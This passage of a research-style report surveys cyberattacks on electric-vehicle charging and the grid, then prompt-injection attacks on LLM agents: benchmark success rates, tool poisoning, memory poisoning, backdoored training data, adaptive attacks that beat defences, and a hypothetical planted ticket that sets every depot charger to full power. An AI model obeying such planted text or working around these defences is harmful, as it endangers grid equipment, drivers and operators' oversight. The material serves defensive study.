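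The formula leaves out reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy and can lower the voltage further. *Electric Vehicle Attack Impact on Power Grid Operation* (2021) finds that attacks using EV chargers can do more damage to grid operation than attacks using household loads.

The whole grid shares one frequency. When load suddenly exceeds generation, the frequency falls because the spinning generators supply the difference from the energy of their motion and slow down. Automatic reserves then raise generation until it matches load again. In Britain, the operator keeps frequency within 0.2 Hz of 50 Hz in normal operation, the statutory limit is 0.5 Hz either way, and relays start disconnecting customers at 48.8 Hz to protect the rest of the system (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025, *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*).

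### False readings at charging stations

*PHANTOM*, a paper by Haider, Podder and colleagues for a 2026 security conference, describes the most elaborate of the recent attack simulations. The simulation connects a standard 14-node transmission model to six 34-node distribution feeders, each with ten charging stations rated between 0.2 and 1 MW. A neural network sets each station's voltage, current and power every tenth of a second, based on the battery levels, grid voltage, demand and frequency it receives.

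The attacker can falsify those readings at compromised stations but cannot send commands. Two learning programs develop the attack by trial and error. One chooses which stations to attack and for how long, and the other chooses how far to shift the readings. Both gain reward for disturbing the system and lose reward when a detector flags the attack. Haider and colleagues do not report what share of stations was attacked.

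The attack moved grid frequency by about 0.0025 Hz when the detector checked readings against fixed rules, and by about 0.001 Hz when the detector was a neural network that looked for suspicious sequences of readings. Both deviations are far too small to matter to a grid operator. The attack programs eventually learned to evade the neural network completely, but their training took about five times as long.

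The results without a detector look more alarming but are harder to accept. Haider and colleagues report a load change of 193 MW, yet sixty stations of at most 1 MW each can draw no more than 60 MW. They give the largest frequency deviation as 0.036 Hz in the text and 0.029 Hz in the plot, and describe it as severe stress close to critical thresholds. Either value would be well within Britain's normal operating band. Voltages at a charger's output also leave their intended range of 390 to 410 V in the simulation, but this output supplies the car, so its voltages cannot be compared with the grid voltage limits above.

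The effect on drivers is clearer. Charging sessions in the simulation often ran beyond acceptable times, and queues grew. *Physics-Informed Learning-based Attack Analytics for Electric Vehicle Charging Management Systems*, an earlier study from the same laboratory by Perry, Haider and colleagues, placed five 55 kW stations on a 33-node distribution network. Normally, a car reached 80% charge in 138 to 211 minutes, depending on the station. Under attack, one station needed 1,543 minutes, more than a day, and another needed 1,141. A third finished in 107 minutes, faster than any station before the attack, which suggests overdelivery and possible battery damage.

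That is a worst case, since Perry and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the control method and the detector's thresholds and keeps access throughout. They also altered messages between real management software and a small bench charger running at about 14 V, and the energy delivered to its battery fell from 22 to 14.1 watt-hours. The bench test confirms that false messages can reduce the energy delivered, but it is limited evidence about a public network.

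### Cars that promise power they do not deliver

Vehicle-to-grid charging lets a parked car return power to the network, so an operator can sell the combined flexibility of a large fleet. *Deceiving Flexibility* (Gun, Wang and Jafarigiv, 2026) simulates such a fleet of 10,000 cars. The operator groups the cars by battery level and by whether they are charging, idle or discharging. It then broadcasts the probability that a car in each group should change what it is doing. Each car identifies its own group and applies that group's probability.

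The simulated attacker has broken into the servers of some car manufacturers and can alter the battery level and power that 30% of the connected cars report. The cars themselves charge as before. The attacker keeps each false report physically possible and close to what the operator's model predicts, so it passes the anomaly check.

In the main test, demand jumps by 50 MW at 10 pm and the utility asks the fleet to cover it. The fleet could have supplied 68.2 MW, but false reports from 30% of the cars lead the operator to address its instructions to groups that many of the cars are not in. Those cars do not respond, and the fleet delivers 25.95 MW, 48% less than the utility asked for.

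Gun and colleagues report that the grid ends up 4.05 MW short and that frequency deviates significantly. Both results depend heavily on the reserves they chose. Their model has two generators with a maximum of 200 MW each, and each already carries 190 MW, which leaves 20 MW spare. The fleet delivers 24.05 MW less than requested, and the generators can make up only 20 MW of that. Another 4.05 MW of reserve would have removed the shortage, but the fleet would still have delivered less than requested. Any planner that relied on the same reports, whether an ordinary optimiser or an LLM agent, would also commit the fleet to more power than it could deliver.

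### False charging requests and the programs that look for them

*Charge Manipulation Attacks Against Smart Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (Jahangir, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2023) studies an attack much closer to intent manipulation. The attacker intercepts a driver's settings and changes the requested energy, start time or end time. Every altered request is well formed, and the attacker raises charging rates by less than 10% of the average to avoid attention. In the illustrated attack, the attacker controls 70% of 5,000 charge points.

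Jahangir and colleagues measured the financial harm to an aggregator, which buys electricity a day ahead for the demand it expects and pays penalties if actual demand differs. They combined charging records from two Californian sites with market prices for one day in January 2023. When the attacker inflated the requested energy, the aggregator's penalties rose from $1,237 to $4,899 and its total cost rose by 13%, from $13,182 to $14,903. Attacks that mixed false energy needs with false times cost more. The study has no network model, so it gives no voltages or frequencies.

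It also proposes a detector, a neural network trained to reproduce the changes in settings that honest drivers make over five minutes. The network raises an alarm when it reproduces a new set of changes badly. It caught all 20 samples of the attack that only inflated energy, and missed one of 20 when the attacker changed start times and two of 20 when the attacker changed end times. It misclassified more than half of the mixed attacks.

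Jahangir and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 91.24% for their detector. Their test sets contained 180 normal samples and 20 attacks, so labeling every sample normal would have scored 90%. They set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of normal samples. An operator who ran the detector every five minutes would make 288 checks a day and could expect about 14 false alarms, and the detector would still miss most of the subtler attacks.

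Other detectors have higher reported scores, but on easier problems. *Cybersecurity of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (Bean and Manias, 2026) surveys this work and finds many accuracies between 91% and nearly 100%. Much of the work uses one public dataset, recorded on test networks with a single charger each. The network attacks in that dataset flood a charger with traffic or probe it for weaknesses. Because the recorded messages are encrypted, a detector trained on that traffic has no access to the requested energy or departure time, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it would detect false values for either.

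### How many chargers must act together

Maksud and Lakshminarayana provide the best figures for a whole country. They use the grid operator's published model of Great Britain's transmission grid, which has 36 zones and about 40 GW of demand. They assume the attacker already controls enough devices and simulate switching on extra load all at once in the zone near London. Without batteries, 660 MW pushes frequency out of its normal range, 900 MW takes it past the statutory limit, and 1,027 MW takes it to 48.8 Hz, the threshold for disconnecting customers. With 500 MW of fast-responding batteries, reaching that threshold takes 1,541 MW.

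These thresholds are approximate for today's grid. The model dates from a 2013 planning statement and assumes constant inertia, the energy stored in spinning generators that slows any change in frequency. The operator has since lowered the minimum inertia it aims for, which makes the grid easier to disturb. More batteries would make it harder to disturb.

For a single city, the attacker needs less power. *MaDEVIoT* (2023) simulates sudden changes in charging in Manhattan. In 2022, an attack on all of Tesla's chargers there would have raised the grid's frequency only from 60 to 60.036 Hz, too little to trigger any protection. In a projection for 2030, manipulating 148 MW of active charging raises the frequency to 61.2 Hz, enough to trip a generator. This would take 63% of Tesla's projected chargers, which the attacker could reach through one central server. Attacking any other charging company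 alone did not trigger the protection.

The table converts these figures into ordinary 11 kW chargers, although a fast-charging network would need far fewer.

| Effect | Power that must change together | Equivalent in 11 kW chargers |
|---|---|---|
| Overload at the example depot | 110 kW on a 60 kW connection | 10 |
| Generator trip in Manhattan, 2030 projection (*MaDEVIoT*) | 148 MW | 13,500 |
| British frequency leaves its normal range (Maksud and Lakshminarayana) | 660 MW | 60,000 |
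| Customers disconnected in Britain, no batteries (Maksud and Lakshminarayana) | 1,027 MW | 93,400 |
| Customers disconnected in Britain, 500 MW of batteries (Maksud and Lakshminarayana) | 1,541 MW | 140,100 |

The thousand depots that start charging together in the earlier example add 60 MW, about one eleventh of the amount needed to push Britain's grid frequency out of its normal range. They could still overload the lines that serve them.

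Kuroptev, Steinke and Karangelos (2026), in *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure*, model attacks on EV charging in Germany, using real data on public charging stations and a reconstruction of the transmission grid. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the system and switches the most damaging combination of chargers. Taking over two charging operators is enough to overload two transmission lines or transformers. Grid operators plan for the loss of any one component, a rule known as N-1, so two simultaneous overloads exceed the safety margin. This can happen even when the frequency reserves can absorb the total change in load, because the attacker can raise charging in one region and cut it in another.

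Their model also shows why installed capacity exaggerates an attacker's power. If an operator has chargers with total capacity $L$ at some point on the grid and a fraction $C$ of it is in use, the attacker can change the load there by at most

$$\Delta P_{\text{up}} = L\,(1-C)\,A, \qquad \Delta P_{\text{down}} = L\,C\,(1+G),$$

where $A$ is the fraction of idle capacity that the attacker can activate and $G$ is the fraction of active capacity that can be made to feed power back. Suppose 100 MW of public chargers are 20% in use, a quarter of the idle capacity has a car waiting, and no car can feed power back. The attacker can then add 20 MW or remove 20 MW. A depot at night is more exposed, since nearly every charger has a van attached.

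### The case for doubting these attacks, and the reply

Jahangir and colleagues doubt that manipulated charging could easily destabilise a grid. Recent versions of OCPP let the operator set a maximum charging rate and add a random delay before a charger carries out an instruction. The rate limit blocks attacks that push chargers above their normal power, and the delay prevents thousands of them from switching at the same time. The N-1 rule gives the grid a further safety margin. They conclude that destabilising a grid would require a very large number of stations, and that electricity markets are the more immediate target.

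The simulations also tend to stop before the protections have finished working. Kuroptev and colleagues count an overload when a line passes a chosen threshold, which the line may be able to carry briefly while operators correct the problem, so the overloads in their results are not blackouts. In *Impact of Electric Vehicles Botnets on the Power Grid* (2021), a 10% rise in load at every node of a 33-node test network overloads lines and also leaves two nodes without supply. But the network is small, and a 10% rise everywhere at once is a demanding assumption.

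These objections apply more strongly to the risk of a national blackout than to the risk of local harm. Ten chargers can each obey their own rate limit and together still exceed the capacity of a 60 kW connection. A random delay gives frequency reserves time to respond, but it does little to protect a cable that stays overloaded for hours. Neither measure prevents a driver's car from receiving too little energy.

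The protections also depend on the attacker being outside the operator's systems. Jahangir and colleagues note that someone with access to the operator's internal settings could bypass the rate limit and the delay, though such access is usually very hard to get. Haider and colleagues note that to get past properly configured encryption, an attacker must first compromise one end of the connection or steal its keys. An LLM agent with permission to change charging settings already works at one of those ends, so someone who can mislead it may not need to break the encryption. The rate limit and delay would still apply unless the agent has permission to change them.

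How far the damage could spread then depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that runs one depot reaches ten chargers, while one that runs a large operator's central server could reach as many chargers as the attackers did in the Manhattan and German simulations. None of the research prototypes described earlier had nearly that much control.

Kuroptev and colleagues propose limiting the reach of any single break-in by dividing each operator's control system into separate segments. For Germany, splitting operators evenly by installed capacity took only 23% more segments than their optimised plan, so a regulator could reasonably use that simpler rule. The segments must not share vulnerabilities. If an operator gave every segment its own copy of the same LLM agent, and all the copies read the same tariff bulletin, one instruction planted in it could affect them all.

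## Laboratory tests on general-purpose agents and their defences

An agent's permissions determine how much damage an attacker could do after hijacking it. Laboratory tests measure how often planted text hijacks an agent, which is the term $P(\text{obey})$ in the earlier product of probabilities. Most of these tests use agents that handle email, payments, web pages or code, and only a few give models industrial documents.

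### How a test works

Much of this research uses the same test environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated workplaces: an office with email, calendar and files; a Slack messaging workspace; a travel agency; and an online bank. Each has a stored state, such as account balances or sent messages, and tools that read or change it.

A test case combines two tasks. The user task is an honest request, such as paying a bill stored in a file. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The software puts the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read and an outsider could realistically write to. When the agent finishes, short programs inspect its output and the state of the bank. One checks whether the agent paid the bill, and another checks whether it sent money to the attacker. No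 language model judges the outcome, because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every injection task in the same workplace. The office has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, Slack has 21 and 5, travel has 20 and 7, and the bank has 16 and 9, which gives 629 cases in total. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. The environment also records how many user tasks the agent completes, since an agent could block every attack by refusing all work.

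The same design would suit the ten-van depot. The user task would be to plan the night's charging, the injection task would be to set all ten chargers to 11 kW, and the check would read the chargers' power settings.

### How often current models follow planted text

In 2024, attacks in this environment succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing models. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 510 cases on four newer models. They compared the environment's fixed attack text with an automated attack in which a second language model rewrites the text after each failure, using a description of what went wrong.

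| Model | Success with fixed text | Success with refined text |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% |

In 28.8% of the refined attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent carried out both the attacker's task and the user's. A user who saw the requested work completed would have had little reason to check what else the agent had done.

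The refined attacks succeeded far more often in the bank (53.7% on average) and in Slack (36.4%) than in the travel agency (17.3%) or the office (11.1%). Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacker's goals in the bank and in Slack look more like things a user would ask for. If so, charging agents would be easy targets, because changing a charger's power is one of the most ordinary things they do.

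Some models resist prompt injection much better than others. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested 80 pairs of tasks from the same environment. The best automated method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but in only about 5% on OpenAI's GPT-5. Attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker would need access to the target model to refine the attack.

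The broadest recent comparison, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), tested attacks through tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to outside tools. The attacker must get the victim to install a malicious tool server, for example by publishing it as a useful package. Its tool descriptions then enter the text the model reads, alongside those of legitimate tools. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 agent frameworks, the software packages that connect a model to its tools. In most scenarios, the goal was to make the agent send out a secret the researchers had planted in its files.

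Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the rate varied widely by model. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of scored runs (2 of 465) against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 49.7% against Amazon's Nova Pro. Anthropic's recent models resisted attacks better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2.

Shaikh and Montaruli count an attack as successful when the agent issues the attacker's tool call. Only 255 of the 2,113 successes delivered the secret to the attacker's server, partly because many of the attacker's tools were dummies that sent nothing. They also found that in 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack in writing and then carried it out. An operator therefore can't treat a warning in the agent's output as proof that the agent stopped.

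None of the 12 frameworks checked tool descriptions for hostile text. The differences in test results came from the models themselves, so a depot operator who switched to a cheaper model could change the whole system's security without altering any other software.

### Defences that work on the model or its text

Developers train a model to rank instructions by fine-tuning it on examples that contain commands at different levels of authority. They reward it for following the operator and the user and for ignoring commands that appear inside data. Most companies that deploy agents can't do this because they don't have access to the model's training.

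Other methods change the model's input without changing the model. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin clearer. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the planted instruction no longer comes last. Both add little overhead, but they still rely on the model to act on these cues.

An input filter tries to remove hostile text before the model sees it. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, describe one that converts each passage $p$ into a list of numbers $e_p$ representing its meaning. The filter compares this list with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of harmless passages and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of known attacks:

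$$\text{score}(p) = \alpha\, d_{\min}(e_p, \mathcal{R}) - \beta\, d_{\min}(e_p, \mathcal{A}),$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest member of a set, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. A passage scores high if it is unlike the harmless examples and close to a known attack, and the filter flags it above a chosen threshold. An attacker who writes something that resembles an ordinary maintenance ticket will get a low score.

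A second model can also act as a guard, screening requests before the main model sees them or inspecting its answers afterwards. MELON, a more elaborate guard, runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one, such as summarising the documents. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the documents, since the user's request was absent from the second run.

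Ramakrishnan and Balaji combined the filter with clear boundaries around retrieved text and a check on the model's response. They tested these defences on seven models with 847 attack cases expanded from 200 templates. The attack success rate fell from 73.2% to 41.0% with the filter, to 23.4% with the boundaries added and to 8.7% with all three. The models included 2023 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the starting rate is weak evidence about current models.

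The full defence also flagged 5.7% of harmless passages, mostly ones containing language that looked like instructions, such as technical documentation describing commands. At this rate, a depot whose agent read 100 harmless maintenance tickets and bulletins a day could expect about six false alarms, and probably more because maintenance tickets are full of such language.

*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result, an attack success rate of 0% over 400 evaluations. But only 200 of those evaluations used the defence. In the other 200, run without it for comparison, 55 attacks succeeded. The test used 55 distinct attacks on two old models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B. One of the three defences was a filter built from patterns in the test's own attack collection.

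Even taken at face value, zero successes in 200 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If only the 55 distinct attacks count as independent, the upper bound is about 5%. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the collection.

### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences this way. Their automated attacks generate candidate texts, score the results, keep the most promising and revise them. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 defences were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time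 against most of the 12.

Chen, Chen and colleagues used some of the same methods in their tests. They turned on AgentDojo's optional defences to see whether their refined attacks still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Defence | Fixed text (Chen, Chen and colleagues) | Refined text (Chen, Chen and colleagues) | Adaptive attack (Nasr and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 47.8% | – |
| Marking untrusted text | 15.3% | 18.8% | above 95% |
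| Repeating the user's request | 12.7% | 14.9% | above 95% |
| Detector that flags injections | 3.3% | 4.1% | above 90% |
| Limiting the available tools | 0.4% | 0.4% | not tested |

The figures in the last column come from different models and settings, so the size of each gap is approximate. But differences between models are unlikely to explain most of each gap. When Nasr and colleagues ran the environment's fixed attacks themselves, the attacks had success rates as low as 1% against marking untrusted text and repeating the request.

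Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, was also vulnerable. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Another defence, MELON, failed against 76% of attacks when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did. Two defences against jailbreaks, tested on requests for harmful content, failed 98% and 100% of the time. Those tests did not involve a power limit, but they suggest that a determined dispatcher could persuade an agent to break a rule that exists only in its instructions.

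Fixed attack sets make a defence look stronger than it is because its designers can see the attacks beforehand. They may train on those attacks, build a filter from them, or stop adjusting the defence once it blocks them all. The attacks were also often written to beat earlier models, and a fixed list cannot be adapted when an attack fails. Wang, Li and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on injection attacks use automated optimisation, yet most defences are tested mainly against handwritten templates.

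In their adaptive tests, Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and when testing detectors they gave the attack program the detector's confidence scores. Someone who can only file tickets at a depot sees no scores and may not know whether the agent read the ticket, so they would do worse unless they could practise on a copy of the same product. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, despite their weakness against skilled ones. A depot operator can reasonably install one, but shouldn't give the agent more authority because of it.

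### Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

Limiting the available tools did best in the table because it doesn't require the model to recognise an attack. This applies least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. If an agent asked to summarise emails has no tool for sending them, planted text cannot make it send one.

The method helps less when the attack needs the same tool as the task. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent allowed to send email. An attacker can use that agent to send confidential data in a plausible message. The tool that sets charging power at the depot poses the same problem.

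*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The paper argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and that developers should restrict what an agent can do. Such restrictions suit charging better than office work, because a depot agent does much the same job every night.

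*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL applies this idea by splitting the agent in two. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short Python program that sets out the steps. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from the untrusted text. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against the operator's rules before making it.

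At the depot, the program might fetch the bookings and tickets, use the quarantined model to identify which chargers are out of service, and call the optimiser with the remaining chargers and a 60 kW limit. A commissioning test planted in a ticket could not add a command to run every charger at full power, because the planning model finishes the program before anything reads the ticket. The operator could also block any value taken from a ticket from reaching the site-limit field.

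CaMeL protects well against planted commands, but much less against false information that the agent legitimately uses. A ticket could still report a working charger as broken, and a booking note could still give a false departure time. Untrusted data can also determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program starts charging when the tariff bulletin announces a cheap period, a false bulletin can change when the fleet charges.

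Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of them. In their example, one agent read a database containing planted text, and a coordinating agent included a summary of the contents in its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed private data to an outsider. The same could happen if one charging agent summarised tickets for another.

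Their solution sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, in a version of AgentDojo extended to groups of agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. The agents completed fewer user tasks with this protection, although the loss was modest for the most capable models. The low rates are more credible than those for filters because planted text cannot reach the planning model, however it is worded. This holds only if the software is correct and the user and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A malicious tool server like the one Shaikh and Montaruli tested would send its text straight to the planning model.

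Stronger separation can also be expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that was highly secure, useful and fast. Some that controlled the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run, and others refused so early that the agent could not complete complex tasks. A slow response matters less for overnight charging than for an agent that must react to a fault within seconds.

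### Poisoned memories and training data

The defences above mostly cover a single session, but some agents store what they learn for later sessions. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could plant a false memory by controlling only a document that the agent reads. The attacker could not see or edit the memory store and took no part in later conversations.

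For the attack to work, the agent must store the false memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured each step separately. They paired documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories, making 700 pairs in all. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 (7.5%) of the 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions.

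Once an agent had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker intended in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. With all three steps combined, up to 66% of attacks on agents' actions succeeded in tasks closely related to the false memory. These figures come from tests of assistants that remember facts about a user, and a depot agent might store different things or nothing. Still, a vendor document could plant the false 5 kWh default from the earlier example in the same way. Some of the defences that Pulipaka and colleagues tried led agents to store fewer false memories, but how well they worked varied by model, and they failed against adaptive attacks.

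An attack on training data requires access much further up the supply chain. The attacker adds examples containing a trigger, so that the finished model drops its safeguards when the trigger appears. Only two of the 37 attack papers that Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed describe such attacks. The attacker controlled training data in one and had access to the training process in the other.

An operator who rents a model has to rely on its developer to keep such examples out. An operator who downloads an open model also has to trust anyone who has modified it. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that fairly light additional training can weaken or remove a model's refusals, so an altered copy may lack protections that the original had in published tests.

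### Why a low success rate may not be low enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). Ramakrishnan and Balaji report an attack success rate of 8.7% against their layered defence, and at that rate ten attempts have about a 60% chance. Even at 0.2%, 100 attempts have an 18% chance. An attacker with access to an open fault form could make 100 attempts with almost no effort.

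Real attempts are not independent, however. Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 1% because it always works at one site in a hundred and never at the rest. Repeating it 100 times at one site still gives only a 1% chance of success. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole experiment twice and got the same verdict in 93.5% of combinations of model, framework and scenario. If the verdicts had been shuffled at random among the combinations, only about 58% would have matched. Success in their test therefore depended mostly on the combination, and sending the same text again would usually give the same result.

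Changing the text between attempts is much more effective. Hofer and colleagues report that success against GPT-5 rose from about 5% to 30% when the attacker had four attempts. Four attempts that each succeed on 5% of task pairs can together cover at most 20% of them, so the two figures must measure success somewhat differently. Still, they show that a rate per attempt can greatly understate the danger from someone who keeps trying.

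An operator can reduce that danger by limiting how many tickets one person may submit and having staff look at flagged tickets before the attacker has tried many variations.

### What carries over to charging

Charging agents use the same models as general-purpose agents, so they are just as prone to confusing data with instructions. A model that often follows planted instructions in office tests is therefore a poor choice for reading tickets at a charging depot. Good results in those tests are weaker evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker's charging commands may look more ordinary than the attack goals tested.

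Much of a charging agent's input is structured telemetry, such as a power reading in kilowatts. A numeric field cannot contain a written instruction, but the benchmarks described here do not test false readings or users who lie about their own needs. An agent that delivered 5 kWh to every van in response to a false request would count as having completed the user's task.

Hard limits can also prevent a successful attack from causing physical harm. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when the attacker's change appears in the simulated workplace. A similar test at the depot would count an attack as successful if the agent set all ten chargers to 11 kW, even if a separate controller kept the site's total draw at 60 kW. A physics gate could stop the command before it reached the chargers.

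Physical feedback gives operators another chance to intervene. An email sent outside the organisation cannot be recalled, but a meter can show an overload within seconds, so the site can reduce charging before the cable overheats. Undercharging is harder to correct the later someone notices it. The depot can deliver at most 60 kWh in an hour, so a manager who discovers at 5 am that the fleet is 390 kWh short cannot have it ready by 6 am.

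## Laboratory tests on models given energy and industrial tasks

Few researchers have attacked a model while it was doing an energy or industrial task. In their tests, the model reads a news report, a data sheet or a question and writes an answer, which the researchers score. The answer doesn't control any equipment, so a wrong one would cause harm only if a person or program acted on it and no later check stopped the action.

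### The first tests on grid tasks

The earliest of these tests date from 2024. Li and colleagues tested their own threat model, in which an outsider alters messages on their way to the language model. They took 423 short messages from a set an earlier study had gathered from public news sources, and asked five models whether each mentioned an incident at a renewable-energy facility, such as a blade falling from a wind turbine. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered correctly 89% to 94% of the time on unaltered messages.

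The researchers then added a hostile instruction to the end of every message. When the instruction was to answer no, all five models missed every one of the roughly 200 real incidents. Their accuracy was still 52.2% because that share of the messages had nothing to do with an incident. When the instruction was to answer yes, four models complied almost every time, while Gemini 2.0 still answered about a fifth of the unrelated messages correctly.

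A third version told the models to reverse their answers. Perfect compliance would have produced scores between 6% and 11%, but the models scored between 33.5% and 43.4%, so they followed this more complicated instruction only part of the time.

Li and colleagues also tested the control-room assistant from their threat analysis. Its instructions contained smart-meter figures for American utilities, which it was only allowed to summarise. All five models refused 100 direct requests for the raw data. When the researchers reworded the request, all five disclosed everything in all 100 tests. The figures were public, so the test did no harm, but a charging operator who put drivers' timetables in an agent's instructions would rely on the same kind of refusal to keep them private.

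In *Exploring the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), Majumder, Dong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how to cause a blackout, and both models refused repeatedly. When they added irrelevant text to a similar request to GPT-4, its answers ranged from a refusal to a detailed plan. They measured how much the answers differed from one another but not how often GPT-4 gave a harmful one. Anyone who received such a plan would still need the access and skill to carry it out.

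In another question, which involved no deception, they asked how to repair a capacitor bank without switching it off. The electrical safety manual of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory prohibits this. The model responded with a warning that the work was extremely dangerous, followed by general guidelines for doing it. Its safety training evidently covered blackouts better than this electrical safety rule. A 60 kW limit at one depot is even more specific, so an operator can't expect general safety training to make a model follow it.

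*ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) graded eight models on power-system tasks, including security. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and three sizes of GAIA, a model built for power dispatch. The cybersecurity questions covered jailbreaks, prompt injections and combinations of attacks. Two separate runs of GPT-4 graded each answer out of ten, and a person decided the grade if the two differed too much.

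For cybersecurity on general questions, GPT-3.5 scored 4.375, GPT-4 9.875, the largest GAIA model 9.75 and the largest Llama 2 model 9.125. The last three also scored between 9 and 10 on questions about dispatch, monitoring and restarting a grid after a blackout.

These grades are hard to interpret as evidence of security. An average of 9.875 could mean that many answers had slight flaws, or that one answer in eighty failed completely. GPT-4 also graded its own answers. In the test by Li and colleagues, a version of GPT-4 followed the planted instructions and missed every incident, so GPT-4's high grade in *ElecBench* probably depends on which attacks Zhou and colleagues chose.

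Li and colleagues added Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 in a later revision of their paper. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of any of the 2024 tests on the leading models of 2026, so the failure rates are not a guide to the models an operator would buy today.

### Planted instructions in industrial documents

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports a larger experiment that included a more recent model. Each of its six tasks required a model to turn untidy industrial paperwork into a structured record.

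| Task | What the model reads | What it writes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product data | An industrial data sheet | A standardised digital product record | 70.4% |
| Quality control | An inspector's notes and a list of defect codes | An inspection report | 70.4% |
| Chemical hazards | A supplier's safety data sheet | A hazard summary | 64.0% |
| Predictive maintenance | Sensor logs and a technician's notes | A work order | 64.0% |
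| Procurement | A supplier's offer | A record of whether the offer meets the requirements | 62.8% |
| Customs | A shipping manifest | Tariff codes and warnings about restricted substances | 59.0% |

Real documents of this kind are often confidential, so the researchers had each of the five models generate one document per task from a template, then reviewed and edited the results. In a passive injection, they hid the attack instruction at a random place in the document, a form of indirect prompt injection. In an active injection, they added it to the end of the prompt, as an attacker might by tampering with an automated request on its way to the model.

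Injections succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). Another 150 runs without an attack served as a baseline. Active injections succeeded in 73.2% of trials and passive ones in 57.0%. Watson and colleagues suggest that text at the end of the prompt has more influence because it is closest to the model's answer.

The number of trials doesn't quite match the description of the experiment. Five documents for each of six tasks, five models, two ways of embedding, five kinds of attack and three wordings of each attack would make 4,500 trials, or 3,000 with only two wordings.

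The average also depends heavily on the choice of models. Attacks on the three small open models succeeded in 83.8% (Mistral-7B), 85.5% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 89.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) of trials, compared with 55.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Watson and colleagues call the Claude model version 4.6 when they describe the experiment and version 5 when they report the results, so it is unclear which one they tested.

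The next table shows results for each of the five payloads, meaning what the planted text tried to make the model do. GPT-4o's figure for suppression is derived from its other rates.

| Payload | Intended effect | Range across the six tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
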